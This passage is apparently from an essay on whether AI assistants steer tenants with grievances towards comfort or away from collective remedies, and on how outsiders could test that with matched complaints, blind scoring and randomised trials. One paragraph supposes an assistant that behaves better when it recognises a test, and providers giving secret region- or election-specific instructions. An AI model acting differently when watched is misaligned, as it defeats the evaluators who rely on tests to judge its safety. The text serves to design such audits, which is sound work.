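OpenAI has also said it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone. The belief that more people should take part in politics is one such view, though a popular one. The six rules therefore have to be about telling people their options, without treating participation as the goal.

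An assistant could reasonably treat a complaint as having a public side if the user has mentioned other people with the same problem, or if a public body is responsible for it. The rent increase meets both conditions, and a damp towel meets neither. Mould in a single flat is less clear, so the assistant could ask whether the neighbours have it too. The answer would help find the cause as well as show whether the problem is shared.

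People are also entitled to a rest from politics. 日本時事新聞 describes an example in the new Spec that is unrelated to politics but could help. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than simply placing the order or flatly refusing. If the tenant had asked for no politics after ten o'clock, the assistant could ask whether she wanted to talk about the council now. It should also make the earlier request easy to undo, because someone who wanted quiet during a bad week in March may have forgotten the request by the time the council votes in June.

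Some users need calm before anything else. The 2025 Spec gives the example of a person who has lost their job, can't pay the rent, and asks a question that suggests they may be thinking of suicide. The assistant should respond to that danger first, and a tribunal deadline can wait. Ordinary anger doesn't need to be calmed first, although someone who is panicking may still take in very little.

If the assistant waits, the later conversation may never happen. The tenant calms down, and the next day she asks about her son's homework. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could mention the deadline when she returns. One without memory could put it on the last line of its reply, where she would see it in the morning. OpenAI now asks its models to distinguish what a user has said from what the models have inferred, so the assistant should bring up the letter she mentioned, not its guess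 that she is short of money.

A government that owns a model can ignore all these rules, or publish them and secretly tell its assistant to do the opposite. Companies can also drop their rules. But published rules let outsiders check an assistant's behaviour against them. Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people understand which of Claude's behaviours it intended. A state-aligned chatbot might come with no honest statement of that kind, but researchers could still compare its replies with those of assistants elsewhere. The researchers couldn't make the government change the chatbot, and its users might never hear about the findings.

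### Testing an assistant from outside

Anyone who can use an assistant can check whether it treats similar grievances differently. A tester could write 40 complaints, make five versions of each that differ only in their target, and collect ten replies to each version, for 2,000 replies in total. For example, a tenant might blame a private landlord in one version, and the council, the national government, an opposition party or the company that made the assistant in the others. Another set could keep the target and change the country. Isley and colleagues note that some sycophancy tests already use matched prompts, usually changing the user's opinion and keeping the task the same.

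Scorers should work without knowing which version they are reading, with the names of targets and countries hidden. For each reply, they would record whether it:

- validates the user's feelings
- endorses the user's belief
- gives a correct rule or deadline
- mentions an individual remedy
- mentions a collective remedy
- urges the user to act, or advises against it

They should report each item separately, because combining them into a single total could again confuse warmth with deference. Some items will also be more reliable than others, because ordinary raters often miss endorsement, while most people can tell whether a reply mentions a tenants' union.

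Suppose the assistant mentions a collective remedy in 60% of the 400 replies about landlords and 45% of the 400 about the council. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because replies to the same complaint tend to be similar, but a gap that large would still need explaining.

A difference between the replies might simply reflect the law. Tenants may have collective remedies against a landlord that don't exist against a council, and the law differs between countries. Local lawyers should therefore list the lawful options for each version before anyone scores the replies.

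Comparing matched complaints won't detect an assistant that soothes everyone equally, because one that never mentioned collective remedies would show no gap between targets. Testers could also have experienced housing advisers answer the same complaints, then compare how often the advisers and the assistant mention such remedies. Advisers have their own leanings, so some should come from a tenants' organisation and others from a general legal advice service.

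Short tests also miss behaviour that appears only in long conversations or only with users the assistant remembers. A provider could give the assistant special instructions only in one region, or only during the week before an election, so testers would need to repeat the test from different places and at different times. The assistant might also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI wants its models to behave the same way in tests as in real use, so that tests measure their safety accurately, but a provider with something to hide would want its assistant to behave better in tests. Testers also can't tell from the replies whether anyone intended the pattern.

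Companies could add complaints like these to tests they already run. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. But a test of rule-following can show that a model left out a remedy only if the rules require the model to mention it.

### Measuring what people do next

Researchers could test whether replies change people's behaviour by adapting the randomised trial outlined earlier for tenants awaiting repairs. Tenants who have just received a rent increase would each get one of the four kinds of reply. The researchers would then record who challenged the increase, spoke to a neighbour about it, contacted a tenants' union or wrote to the council.

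A university or a tenants' union could run a small trial, but it would detect only large effects. If 10% of tenants normally take some action, a trial with about 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. Detecting a fall to 7% would take about 1,350 people in each group.

More action isn't always better. The reply that agrees with everything might lead to the most action and also the most evictions. Researchers should therefore ask tenants which options they knew about, how things turned out and whether they regret what they did. Asking what tenants knew would distinguish those who freely decided that 162 a month wasn't worth the trouble of the joint challenge from those who would have joined but never heard of it.

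Researchers in such a trial would have to give everyone full information well before the tribunal's 28-day deadline, which leaves perhaps two weeks to compare the groups. The trial therefore couldn't show what happens to someone who confides in an assistant for years.

Neighbours also talk to each other. If a tenant on the second floor learns about the joint challenge from her assistant and puts up a notice, people whose assistants offered only comfort will read it too. The difference between the groups would look smaller than it is. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in a building the same kind of reply. They could also test whether one well-informed tenant can bring in the rest, by giving the fuller reply to a single household in some buildings and to none in others. Both designs would need many more tenants, because people in the same building tend to act alike.
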